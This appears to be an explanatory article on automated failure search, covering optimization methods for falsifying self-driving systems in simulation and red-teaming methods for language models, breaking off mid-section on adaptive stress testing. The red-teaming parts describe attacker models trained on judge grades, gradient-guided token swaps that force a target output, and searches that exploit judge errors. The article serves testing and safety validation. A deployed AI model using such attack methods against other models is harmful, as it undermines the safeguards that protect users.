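# Search methods for finding AI failures in continuous scenario parameters and in text

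## What a search for failures works on: scenario parameters and text

Automated failure search tests a computer system by generating inputs, running the system on each one and looking for an input that makes it break a stated requirement. Engineers use it when failures are rare and there are too many inputs to test them all. The practice developed separately in two fields. Builders of self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and robots use simulators and search over numbers such as speeds, distances and sensor errors. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, search over the text that a model receives, as part of what they call red teaming. The driving system, controller or language model being tested is called the *system under test*, and a language model in this role is also called the *target model*.

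### The loop that the methods share

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h when a slower car moves into its lane from the side. Engineers call this manoeuvre a cut-in and the self-driving car the ego vehicle. A search method proposes a specific cut-in, such as one 20 m ahead at 60 km/h. A simulator runs it, and a monitor computes a number from the recording, such as the smallest distance between the two cars. One run of the system under test on one input is a *trial*, and the number is its *score*; a lower score means the trial came closer to failure. The search method uses the scores so far to choose the next cut-in. This loop repeats until a trial ends in failure or the *budget* of trials, computation, time or money runs out.

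Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, run this loop on simulated vehicles and other machines. They count the simulations it uses, since each one takes a lot of computation. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes the same loop for language models, with four roles: a goal generator picks the failure to look for, an attacker writes the text, the target system replies and a scorer rates the reply. Only the goal generator is really new, because a driving test usually has one requirement from the start, such as "no collision", while a language model can fail in many ways. Studies of language models therefore often report an *attack success rate*, the share of test goals for which a search finds a failure within its budget.

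### What counts as finding a failure

Here x is an input and f(x) is what happens when the system runs on it. In a driving test, f(x) is a record of where every vehicle was at each moment; for a language model, it is the reply. *Falsification* means finding any x for which f(x) violates the requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls such an x a counterexample and distinguishes falsification from two other tasks. The first is finding the most likely failure, which is the counterexample with the highest probability p(x), where p models how often the real environment produces each input. The second is estimating the overall probability of failure.

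Which failures are useful depends on the task. A car that swerves across at 3 m/s on ice, 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle, may well cause a crash, and that crash is a valid result for falsification even though few drivers will ever meet such a car. In a search for the most likely failure, a milder cut-in that still causes a crash would be a better result. Corso and colleagues build this preference into the score, where lower is better. A trial without a failure keeps its ordinary score, and a failing trial gets −p(x), so more probable failures rank better. The same distinction applies to text. A jumble of word fragments that breaks a language model is a valid counterexample even if no ordinary user would type it.

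Requiring "no collision" is too strict for cut-ins, because in some of them no driver could avoid a collision. UN Regulation No. 157, which sets the rules for automated lane keeping from UNECE (the United Nations' economic commission for Europe), separates preventable from unpreventable cut-ins by simulating a competent and careful human driver. In one version, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and then 0.75 seconds to start braking. A sensible requirement is that the system avoids every collision the simulated driver would have avoided.

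### How much the search can see

A *black-box* search uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A *white-box* search can also use the system's internals, such as a language model's weights and gradients. The gradients indicate how the score would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent the input. Corso and colleagues also treat a system as a black box when engineers know its internals but cannot reason about them. For example, engineers can formally prove properties of small neural networks, but generally not of networks with millions of parameters. Black-box testing scales to such large networks, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe.

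Access to a language model depends on what its developer has released. Anyone who downloads an open model can compute its gradients. A commercial model behind an interface may return only text, in which case a white-box method has to do part of its search on a substitute, called a *surrogate model*.

### Scores for driving

Search methods depend on graded scores because a pass or fail result doesn't show how close a trial came to failing. A cut-in that misses by 10 m and one that misses by 10 cm both pass, so until the search finds a first failure, no trial looks more promising than another.

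The simplest score for driving is *miss distance*, the distance between two vehicles at their closest point. Another is time to collision. For one vehicle behind another at constant speeds, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the gap divided by the closing speed. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) replays a real cut-in in front of an automated car. The gap shrank from 12 m to 5 m in 2.5 seconds, and the closing speed peaked at 4.4 m/s. At that speed, a 5 m gap would close in 1.1 seconds, and UNECE's first driver model treats a time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous. The score also changes gradually with the input. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) shows that time to collision grows as the other car's speed approaches that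 of the ego vehicle.

*Robustness* extends the idea to any requirement that engineers can write in a formal language for statements about quantities over time. The requirement "speed at most 120" has, at any one moment, a margin of 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the time window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. Negative robustness means the requirement is violated. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a car that must not exceed 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle early in the run and none afterward, the car reaches 119.6 within the window, so the robustness is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so the robustness is −0.21 and the run is a counterexample. The measure's weakness is that a single moment determines the whole score. That moment can jump as the input changes, so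 the score has kinks and several separate low points. For this reason, falsification tools mostly rely on methods that need no derivatives.

### Scores for language models

Text has no natural measure of distance to failure, so researchers use two substitutes. The first is a *judge*, a classifier or language model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, or how bad it is. The judge in *Value Probes* (2026) rates from 0 to 100 how far the target's replies show the behaviour under test, and is instructed to ignore what the other side merely asked for. The judge in *RedDarwin* (2026) grades from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a failure. Both scales rise towards failure, so a search that minimises its score has to flip the sign. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses the majority verdict of three judges from different companies. Some failures need no judge. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement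 Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, for example, scores needless refusals with a fixed rule that detects a refusal.

Judges sometimes misrate replies. In a check of 100 replies for *RedDarwin*, two human annotators agreed with the judge about success in 95 and 96 cases. That is accurate enough for rough comparisons between methods, but the errors matter more inside a search, because a method that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the best-rated ones will also collect the replies that the judge overrates.

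The second substitute is the likelihood of a target text. The researcher chooses a reply y that would count as a failure and measures the probability that the model gives it after the prompt x. The score is the negative log-likelihood, L(x) = −log P(y | x). *Faster-GCG* (2024) gives this as an example of a loss for searches over *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Almost any change in the prompt changes the score, but computing it requires access to the model's probabilities.

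Corso and colleagues ask that a score fall below some threshold exactly when the system fails. Robustness does so at zero, but L(x) meets this condition only partially. Suppose the model always prints its most probable next token. If L(x) is below log 2, about 0.69, y as a whole has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens does too, and the model must print y. Above that value, the model may or may not print y, since a token can be the most probable one with a probability of only 30%.

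### Two examples and the size of their spaces

A search for failures can vary *scenario parameters*, numbers that each fix part of a simulated situation, such as a cut-in, where one car changes lane in front of another. UNECE's list of parameters for cut-ins includes the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the lateral speed of the car changing lane, with road friction as a possible addition. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) simulated cut-ins over ranges of both cars' speeds, the gap and the lateral speed. Friction could plausibly range from 0.1 on ice to 1.0 on dry asphalt.

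| Parameter | Range | Step with ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 20–130 km/h | 12.2 km/h |
| Speed of the cutting-in car | 10–120 km/h | 12.2 km/h |
| Lateral speed | 0.1–3 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Gap | 0–60 m | 6.7 m |
| Road friction | 0.1–1.0 | 0.1 |

Ten levels for each of five parameters give 10⁵, or 100,000, scenarios. At one second per simulation, a single computer can run them all in 28 hours. But a grid this coarse can miss a failure that occurs only within a 2 m range of gaps. A hundred levels per parameter would catch most such failures, but the simulations would take more than 300 years.

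Much of this space doesn't test the ego vehicle. If the other car moves sideways too slowly, the ego vehicle passes before the other car reaches its path. Alms and colleagues show that, at constant speeds, the lateral speed must exceed the lateral distance times the closing speed, divided by the gap plus both cars' lengths. With 1.6 m to cross, a closing speed of 40 km/h, a 20 m gap and cars each 5 m long, the lateral speed must exceed 0.59 m/s.

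The goal in the text example is to find a string of 20 tokens that makes a small open model print a fixed, harmless sequence, such as a well-known quotation. The sequence stands in for a reply that the model ought not to give, and success can be checked by comparing the output with it. The sequence should be longer than 20 tokens so that the string cannot simply contain it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used almost the same task to measure what models have memorised. They looked for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text exactly. Their search starts with five random tokens, then tries one token fewer after a success and five more after a failure. Many famous quotations had prompts shorter than themselves, while texts that appeared online after the model's training did not. The difficulty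 of the example therefore depends heavily on the chosen sequence.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings of 20 tokens. Changing one token of a given string allows 639,980 possibilities, more than six times the number of points in the coarse grid of cut-ins.

A search can succeed even in a very large space. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that, when placed before passages from Wikipedia, would make three open models produce the correct next token. Prompts of at most 10 tokens were enough at least 97% of the time, even though they call the space of token sequences intractably large. A single next token is a far easier target than a whole quotation, but the result shows that useful strings exist and that a guided search can find them.

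### Lists, sequences and whole prompts

The size of both spaces depends on how the engineer describes the input. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reduce 50 seconds of driving to 10 numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings, and interpolate between them. A search can instead choose a separate *disturbance*, a change to the environment, at every time step. Suppose the driver who cuts in can change lateral speed ten times a second for five seconds. With ten possible speeds at each of the 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, which is 10⁴⁵ times as many as the 100,000 combinations in the grid but still far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ strings in the text example. The Stanford AI Lab points out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. But if the simulator reveals its state, a search that builds the sequence step by step can use the cars' current positions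 to choose the next disturbance.

Text allows a similar choice between searching token by token and treating a whole prompt as one candidate. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) takes the first approach, using a method borrowed from attacks on language models that swaps tokens without adding or removing any. Many of the strings the method produced in that paper were ungrammatical. *AutoRISE* takes the second approach and has an *attacker model*, a second language model, write the prompt. Fluent prompts are a small fraction of all possible prompts. If a writer had ten reasonable choices for each token, there would be 10²⁰ fluent prompts of 20 tokens, which is still far too many to list but a factor of 10⁷⁰ fewer than without that restriction.

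### Random trials as the baseline

The simplest search draws every input at random, without using the scores. If a share p of inputs fails, the first failure takes 1/p trials on average, and the chance of at least one failure in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Random trials need no tuning, can run in parallel and also yield an estimate of p. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it finds failures in fewer trials or with less total computation.

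Alms and colleagues compared five driver models on their set of cut-ins and counted collisions in 3.3% to 26.9% of runs, depending on the model and the speed range. At 3.3%, random search of the same set needs 30 trials on average to find a collision, and 89 for a 95% chance of finding one. At 26.9%, it needs about four on average. These figures somewhat overstate how well random search finds failures, because the model with the most collisions is the regulation's careful human driver, and the cut-ins where it crashes count as unpreventable. Some of the other models' collisions presumably happen in those same cut-ins and would not count as failures.

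Failures are harder to find in mature systems. If one cut-in in a million leads to a failure, random search needs a million trials on average to find one, and three million for a 95% chance of finding one. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) gives this rarity and the many dimensions of the search space as main reasons why direct sampling breaks down. The odds are far lower for random tokens. Even if a trillion different 20-token strings produced the quotation, the probability of drawing one at random would be about 10⁻⁷⁸. A stronger baseline for text samples whole prompts from a language model without feeding scores back.

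### The methods

Better methods get more information from each trial. For a fixed list of parameters, Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate model to the scores and runs the next trial where the surrogate predicts a low score or is very uncertain. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, samples candidates from a distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. For sequences of disturbances, adaptive stress testing uses tree search or reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward; the reward here is the negative of the score. Gradient-guided search over tokens uses a model's gradients to shortlist token swaps that are likely to help. Other methods use a model as the attacker. Some researchers train the attacker by reinforcement learning on a judge's grades. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does this with a reward formula that multiplies several grades,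 so a prompt that strays from its goal earns almost no reward. Others keep the attacker's weights fixed and have it revise its prompt after each reply from the target.

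## Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES on a fixed list of scenario parameters

When the list of scenario parameters is fixed, every trial is a point with the same few coordinates, and a search can use the scores of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. Bayesian optimization and the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) are two black-box methods that do this.

### Bayesian optimization step by step

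The search starts with a few trials spread over the whole space. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) use Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each parameter's range into as many slices as there are trials and puts one trial in each slice. They follow a rule of thumb of two to five initial trials per parameter, or 10 to 25 trials for the five cut-in parameters.

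A Gaussian process then turns these scores into a prediction for every cut-in that nobody has simulated. It treats the unknown scores as random quantities with a joint normal distribution, in which similar inputs tend to have similar scores. The *kernel* defines how quickly this similarity fades with distance. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−r²/2), where r² = Σ ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / ℓᵢ)²

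Here v is the variance of the score before any trial. Each parameter has its own *length scale* ℓᵢ, roughly the distance over which the score changes noticeably. The scores of two cut-ins have a correlation of 0.61 if the cut-ins are one length scale apart, and 0.01 if they are three apart. Software usually fits the length scales by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the observed scores most probable.

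For an untested input x, the process gives a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance s²(x):

μ(x) = c + kᵀK⁻¹(y − c)

s²(x) = v − kᵀK⁻¹k

The vector y lists the scores, and c is the average score assumed beforehand. K holds the kernel values between all pairs of trials, and k holds those between x and each trial. Near a trial, the mean is close to the observed score and the variance is close to zero. Far from every trial, the mean approaches c and the variance approaches v. For a noisy simulator, engineers add the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

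An acquisition rule turns the mean and the variance into a decision about the next trial. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, name expected improvement as the most common one. If y_best is the lowest score so far, then

EI(x) = (y_best − μ(x)) · Φ(z) + s(x) · φ(z), where z = (y_best − μ(x)) / s(x)

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. EI(x) is the average amount by which a trial at x would beat the best score, with a worse result counting as zero. It is high where the model predicts a low score and also where the prediction is very uncertain. The computer looks for the x with the highest value, which is cheap because it needs no simulation. The simulator then runs that x, the new score joins the data, and the cycle repeats.

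Two other rules appear in driving studies. Probability of improvement considers only the chance of beating the best score, not the size of the improvement, so it tends to stay close to the best trial. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the fitted process and runs the trial at that function's lowest point.

### One step on the cut-in

Take the motorway cut-in again, with the ego vehicle at 100 km/h. Only the gap varies, from 0 to 60 m, and the other car's speed, from 40 to 100 km/h. The score is the miss distance. Three initial trials give these invented scores:

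- 50 m gap, 90 km/h: 28 m
- 20 m gap, 80 km/h: 8 m
- 40 m gap, 50 km/h: 12 m

Let c be the average score, 16 m, let the standard deviation √v be 10 m, and let the length scales be 20 m and 20 km/h. The trials with scores of 28 m and 8 m are 1.5 length scales apart in gap and 0.5 in speed, so r² is 2.5 and their correlation is 0.29. With all three trials included, the formulas give the following values for three candidates.

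| Candidate cut-in | Predicted score μ | Standard deviation s | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m, 75 km/h | 6.7 m | 3.2 m | 2.0 m |
| 20 m, 60 km/h | 8.6 m | 6.6 m | 2.4 m |
| 5 m, 45 km/h | 13.4 m | 9.7 m | 1.7 m |

The cut-in at 20 m and 60 km/h has the highest expected improvement, although its predicted score is slightly worse than the 8 m already found. The candidate at 15 m and 75 km/h has a better prediction, but it is so close to an earlier trial that a large improvement is unlikely. Suppose the simulator returns 3 m for the cut-in at 20 m. With this fourth score in the data, the expected improvement at 15 m and 75 km/h drops from 2.0 m to 0.3 m, while at 5 m and 45 km/h it only drops to 1.1 m. The search therefore moves towards shorter gaps and slower cars.

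### Where the model breaks down

Fitting the process involves inverting K, which has one row per trial, so the work grows with the cube of the number of trials. Going from 1,000 trials to 20,000 multiplies the work of one fit by 8,000. A crude remedy is to fit the process to only the most recent trials. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) used only the last 100 and did about as well as a far more complicated approximation on problems with about 20,000 trials.

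Jumps in the score are harder to repair. At a 20 m gap and a closing speed of 40 km/h, the other car reaches the ego vehicle's path in time only if its lateral speed exceeds 0.59 m/s. If the score is the time to collision with a car in the ego vehicle's own lane, then just below 0.59 m/s there is no such car, and the score takes a large default value chosen by the engineer. Just above that speed, the score may be less than two seconds. A smooth curve can pass through both values only if the length scale is short, and the kernel has just one length scale per parameter for the whole space, so the jump makes the predictions worse even in regions where the score changes gradually.

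Having many parameters causes a similar problem. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random points is n/6, where n is the number of parameters. With a length scale of 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of 0.51 with two parameters and 0.0003 with 24. With 24 parameters, each trial therefore carries almost no information about the others. Hvarfner and colleagues found that in this setting, even 5,000 evenly spread trials are effectively uncorrelated under the model.

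### The dispute over many parameters

*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) reports a widespread belief that Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process stops working at about 20 parameters. Of the many remedies researchers have proposed, some assume that only a few parameters matter or that the score is a sum of simpler parts, and others confine the search to a small region around the best trial.

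Hvarfner and colleagues argued in 2024 that the length scales caused the problem. Common software starts from a prior, a probability distribution over length scales, that favours short ones. Hvarfner's group made the length scales favoured by the prior grow with √n and changed little else. In the example above, the length scale would rise from 0.5 with two parameters to 1.73 with 24, and the correlation between typical points would stay at 0.51. With this change, the standard method beat the specialised ones on a range of real-world problems, some with thousands of parameters.

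Researchers who replied accepted the result but disagreed about the reason. Papenmeier and colleagues pointed to the fitting procedure. Software adjusts the length scales by following the gradient of the likelihood from a starting value. If that value is short and there are many parameters, the gradient is numerically zero and the length scales don't move. In their test with 1,000 parameters, a length scale that started at 0.69 stayed there. If they are right, the method needs only a long enough starting value. Their own version, which has no prior on the length scales, did as well as the best existing methods. They also found that at around 1,000 parameters the good results come from local search, which makes small changes to the best trials, rather than from an accurate model.

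Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced the flexible Gaussian process with a linear model in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They first mapped the inputs onto a sphere, because a plain linear model always sends the search to the edge of the space. The linear model matched the best methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters and 1,000 trials each. It generally predicted worse than the flexible model on evenly spread test points, so accurate prediction across the whole space is unlikely to explain the search's success.

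In November 2026, *BO-Arena* compared the main methods on the same six problems with a single, carefully checked code base. It found no convincing evidence that any of the more complex models beats a standard Gaussian process with scaled length scales. Several published comparisons had used a faulty or outdated version of that baseline or left it out. Switching off the extra sampling near the best trials made no difference to the standard method on three problems, which weakens one part of Papenmeier and colleagues' explanation. The search could still be local without the extra sampling, because Hvarfner and colleagues proved that expected improvement favours points close to the best trial when the model is uninformed.

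The old limit of 20 parameters therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. But the new results come from a narrow set of six problems, such as simulated walking robots and reducing the mass of a car design, and none is a search for failures. *BO-Arena* found that the ranking of methods on common synthetic test functions varied by function. A cut-in with five to ten parameters is below the disputed range anyway.

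### CMA-ES step by step

CMA-ES works in generations, each with five steps. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the distribution of candidate trials by a mean m, a step size σ, and a covariance matrix C that gives the distribution its shape.

1. **Sample.** Draw a population of new trials xₖ = m + σdₖ, where each dₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The default population is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, which is six trials for two parameters and eight for five.
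2. **Rank.** Run the trials, sort them by score and keep the better half. These receive weights wᵢ that add up to 1, with the largest weight for the best trial.
3. **Move the mean.** Compute the average selected step d̄ = Σ wᵢdᵢ and set m ← m + σd̄.
4. **Reshape the covariance.** Widen the cloud in the directions of the successful steps:

   p ← (1 − a)p + √(a(2 − a)e) · d̄

   C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ

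5. **Adapt the step size.** Compare the recent path of the mean with a random walk:

   q ← (1 − b)q + √(b(2 − b)e) · C^(−1/2)d̄, using C from before step 4

   σ ← σ · exp((b/g)(‖q‖/E − 1))

The vectors p and q are running sums of recent steps and start at zero. If successive steps point the same way, q grows longer than E, the average length of a standard normal vector, and σ increases. If the steps cancel each other out, σ shrinks. The number e = 1/Σwᵢ² is the effective number of trials in the average. The constants a, b, g, c₁ and c₂ are computed from n and the weights by fixed formulas. Hansen's current default also narrows the cloud in the directions of the worse half of the trials, but the equation for C omits this step.

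CMA-ES leaves users little to tune. *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (Santoni, Raponi and colleagues, 2023) lists only the starting point, the initial step size, a stopping rule and, optionally, the population size.

### One generation on the cut-in

This example uses the same two parameters and starts in the middle of both ranges, with m = (30 m, 70 km/h) and σ = 20. The cloud is circular, so C is the identity matrix. Here are six draws with invented scores, already ranked.

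| Rank | Gap | Speed | Step d | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 50 km/h | (−0.50, −1.00) | 2 m | 0.637 |
| 2 | 10 m | 75 km/h | (−1.00, 0.25) | 5 m | 0.285 |
| 3 | 35 m | 55 km/h | (0.25, −0.75) | 10 m | 0.078 |
| 4 | 25 m | 95 km/h | (−0.25, 1.25) | 17 m | – |
| 5 | 40 m | 80 km/h | (0.50, 0.50) | 21 m | – |
| 6 | 55 m | 65 km/h | (1.25, −0.25) | 25 m | – |

The weighted average step is d̄ = (−0.58, −0.62), so the mean moves to a gap of 18.3 m and a speed of 57.5 km/h. For two parameters, the formulas give e = 2.03, a = 0.62, b = 0.45, g = 1.45, c₁ = 0.15 and c₂ = 0.06. The new covariance matrix has 0.91 and 0.93 on its diagonal and 0.11 off it. The cloud is now about 13% longer along the diagonal where gap and speed fall together than across it, so the next generation will contain more cut-ins that are both closer and slower. σ falls from 20 to 18.9 because the vector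 q has length 1.01, which is shorter than the average of 1.25 for a random vector. A small drop is normal here because q started from zero.

### What ranks gain and lose

This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so nothing would change if the last trial had scored 25,000 instead of 25. Hansen calls this invariance to order-preserving transformations. The search runs identically whether the score is a distance, its square or its logarithm. A Gaussian process lacks this invariance, and a single huge value can distort its predictions over a wide area. The invariance is useful in falsification, where a requirement may combine a margin in metres with another in km/h, and where simulators return arbitrary large numbers for runs that end early.

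Using ranks also reduces the effect of noise. An error in a score matters only if it changes the order of the trials, and the mean moves to a weighted average of several good trials, so a single lucky result doesn't decide where the search goes. However, Hansen notes that the step-size rule works poorly on very noisy scores. Ranking also gives the search no guidance when all trials in a generation have the same score, as they do with a pass or fail result before the first failure.

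The covariance matrix handles parameters that have different scales and parameters that matter only in combination, but it needs a reasonable starting point. The gap has a range of 60 and road friction has a range of 0.9, so an engineer should first rescale both ranges to the same width.

CMA-ES is robust, but it needs many trials. It ignores how much scores differ, and it retains old trials only through their effect on m, σ, C and the two paths, whereas a Gaussian process keeps every trial and uses its exact score. Learning the shape of the cloud is also slow, because C has about n²/2 separate entries. Hansen's formula for how long C takes to absorb new information gives about 80 trials for five parameters, about 320 for ten and over 30,000 for 100 under the default settings. Long thin valleys in the score can be quicker to learn, because p captures a direction that many successive steps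 share.

CMA-ES is not guaranteed to find the lowest robustness score. Scores often have several separate low regions, and the samples can settle in one that contains no failure. Hansen recommends restarting with a larger population. The falsification tool ForeSee instead runs CMA-ES inside a tree search.

### Bayesian optimization on a motion planner

Awasthi and colleagues tested a motion planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path, on a straight two-lane road with a slower vehicle ahead. They varied the speeds of both vehicles and the initial distance between them. The planner's equations prevent it from causing a collision, so the team looked for cases where the planner's vehicle leaves the road or the solver finds no valid path at the start.

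For comparison, they first ran a full grid of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 trials, which contained 56 road departures and 52 solver failures. They then ran Bayesian optimization ten times in each of four set-ups, with 15 initial trials and at most 150 in total. The score was either the largest sideways displacement or the solver's status, which only separates success from failure. The acquisition rule was either Thompson sampling or probability of improvement.

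Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure in every run. Probability of improvement missed one kind in 5 of 10 runs with the displacement score and in 2 of 10 with the solver status. With the solver status as the score, the model had no useful data until the first failure, so the search was effectively pure exploration until then. Thompson sampling with displacement was the most consistent combination.

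The search took fewer than 100 trials on average to find the first failure of each kind, and the study concludes that the method is 10 to 100 times more efficient than the grid. But a full grid is a weak baseline for a search that stops at the first failure. Based on the failure counts in the grid, random sampling would find a road departure after about 24 trials on average, a solver failure after about 26, and both after about 37. The study didn't include a random baseline, so it doesn't show that the model helped.

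A six-parameter version added the ego vehicle's sideways position, wind and road friction, which enlarged the grid to 19,800 trials. Of these, 6,174 were road departures and 720 were solver failures, so random search would need an average of about 3 trials to find a road departure and 28 to find a solver failure. In one run with the displacement score, Bayesian optimization took 472 trials to find a solver failure. The chance that random search would take that long is less than one in ten million. The score is probably the cause. When the solver fails at the start, the vehicle never moves, so its displacement looks perfectly safe and the search moves away from such scenarios. A guided search can therefore do much worse than random search when its score doesn't register the failure. Alternating between the two scores reduced both the average number of trials and the variation between runs.

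### Combining cheap and expensive simulators

A search can also save time through *multi-fidelity* testing, which combines a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, realistic one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the parameters of the best scenarios so far. Its method for choosing between simulators would also work with Bayesian optimization or CMA-ES.

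Before the search, the method runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the two agree on pass or fail. It then uses these results to train a classifier that predicts agreement from the scenario parameters. During the search, a scenario goes to the faster simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise to the slower one. Predicting agreement is easier than predicting the score, because the classifier doesn't have to reproduce the driving system's behavior.

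The tests covered emergency braking for a pedestrian and a cut-in, both with the driving system Autoware Mini, and a highway lane change with the motion planner FrenetiX. One of the two simulators ran 1.8 to 4 times faster than the other. The table gives the average number of failures per search over six runs, counting only those that the slower simulator confirmed. The surrogate column shows results for searches in which a model predicts the scores and replaces the slower simulator when its prediction is clear enough.

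| Scenario | Search time | Cheap only | Expensive only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 h | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 2.5 h | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 h | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Overall, Sorokin and colleagues found 2.1 times as many failures as with the slow simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs. The search times exclude the final confirmation of failures. The fast simulator alone was nearly useless and led to no confirmed failures in the cut-in scenario. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones, but nearly all of these were scenarios that passed.

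It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the classifier. Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice between the two simulators and found that the classifier gave 17% more failures for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX. They take this as evidence that the learned choice produces the gains. But if the classifier gave only 22% more failures on the lane change, the random choice should have found about 36 there, more than twice as many as the expensive simulator alone. Most of the improvement would then come from mixing the simulators, even at random.

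Collecting the classifier's training data also takes time, 7.4 hours for Autoware. In the emergency-braking scenario, spreading that time over six searches raised SimFusion's average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with about 142 seconds for the slower simulator alone. For a single search, SimFusion would need about 152 seconds per failure, so it saves time only when engineers reuse the classifier. SimFusion also misses failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator, 20% of them failed in the slower one for emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX.

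Bayesian optimization also has a multi-fidelity version. Sorokin and colleagues describe MFBO-Drive, a 2026 method by Osikowicz and colleagues that chooses both the next scenario and how detailed its simulation should be.

### Choosing between the two

The choice between Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES depends first on how long each trial takes, because that determines how many trials can be run. *Optimizing with Low Budgets* (2023) compared optimizers on standard test functions. With 10 trials per parameter, the Bayesian optimizer SMAC beat CMA-ES, but with more trials CMA-ES beat all the others. A trial of the highway lane change in the slow simulator took about 320 seconds, so one computer can run 90 of them in eight hours. For five parameters that is 18 trials per parameter, which favours Bayesian optimization. At one second per trial, the same computer can run 28,800 trials in eight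 hours. That is plenty for CMA-ES to learn the shape of its sampling distribution, while fitting a Gaussian process to all the trials would take longer than running the simulations.

With a budget of roughly 20 to 100 trials per parameter, the choice of method should depend on how smooth the score is. A Gaussian process suits a score that changes gradually, and CMA-ES suits one with jumps, outliers or moderate noise. When trials are scarce, having more parameters favours Bayesian optimization, provided that the Gaussian process's length scales grow with √n, where n is the number of parameters. This is because the number of trials CMA-ES needs before its covariance matrix is of much use rises roughly with n². In every case, an engineer should start with about 50 random trials. If 5% of the space fails, these trials have a 92% chance of finding a failure. If they find none, they can serve as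 the initial sample for Bayesian optimization.

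## Tree search and reinforcement learning in adaptive stress testing

Five parameters can describe a cut-in only if the other driver keeps to a fixed plan, but a pedestrian at a crosswalk can speed up, stop or turn at any moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) divide such a scene into up to 100 time steps and choose a new disturbance at each one. A disturbance consists of six numbers: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A scene therefore takes up to 600 numbers with one pedestrian and up to 1,200 with two.

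The number of parameters alone doesn't rule out the methods for fixed lists. Bayesian optimization has worked with thousands of parameters, although CMA-ES would have to estimate a covariance matrix with about 180,000 distinct entries. The bigger drawback is that both methods treat a whole run as one point with one score. If two runs share their first 50 disturbances, they are in the same situation at step 50, so whatever happens later in one run gives information about the other. Adaptive stress testing can use this information because it builds the sequence one disturbance at a time.

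### The search as a decision process

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step choices. It has four parts:

- The state s contains everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of all road users and the internal memory of the system under test.
- The action is the disturbance x that the search chooses.
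- The transition is one step of the simulator, in which the system under test also reacts.
- The reward is a number that the search receives after each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. The goal of the search is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run.

The goal is the most likely failure. If p(x | s) is the probability density of a disturbance in a given state, the search should maximise the product of these densities over all steps, on condition that the run ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues turn this goal into a reward:

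- log p(x | s) at every step before the end
- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance

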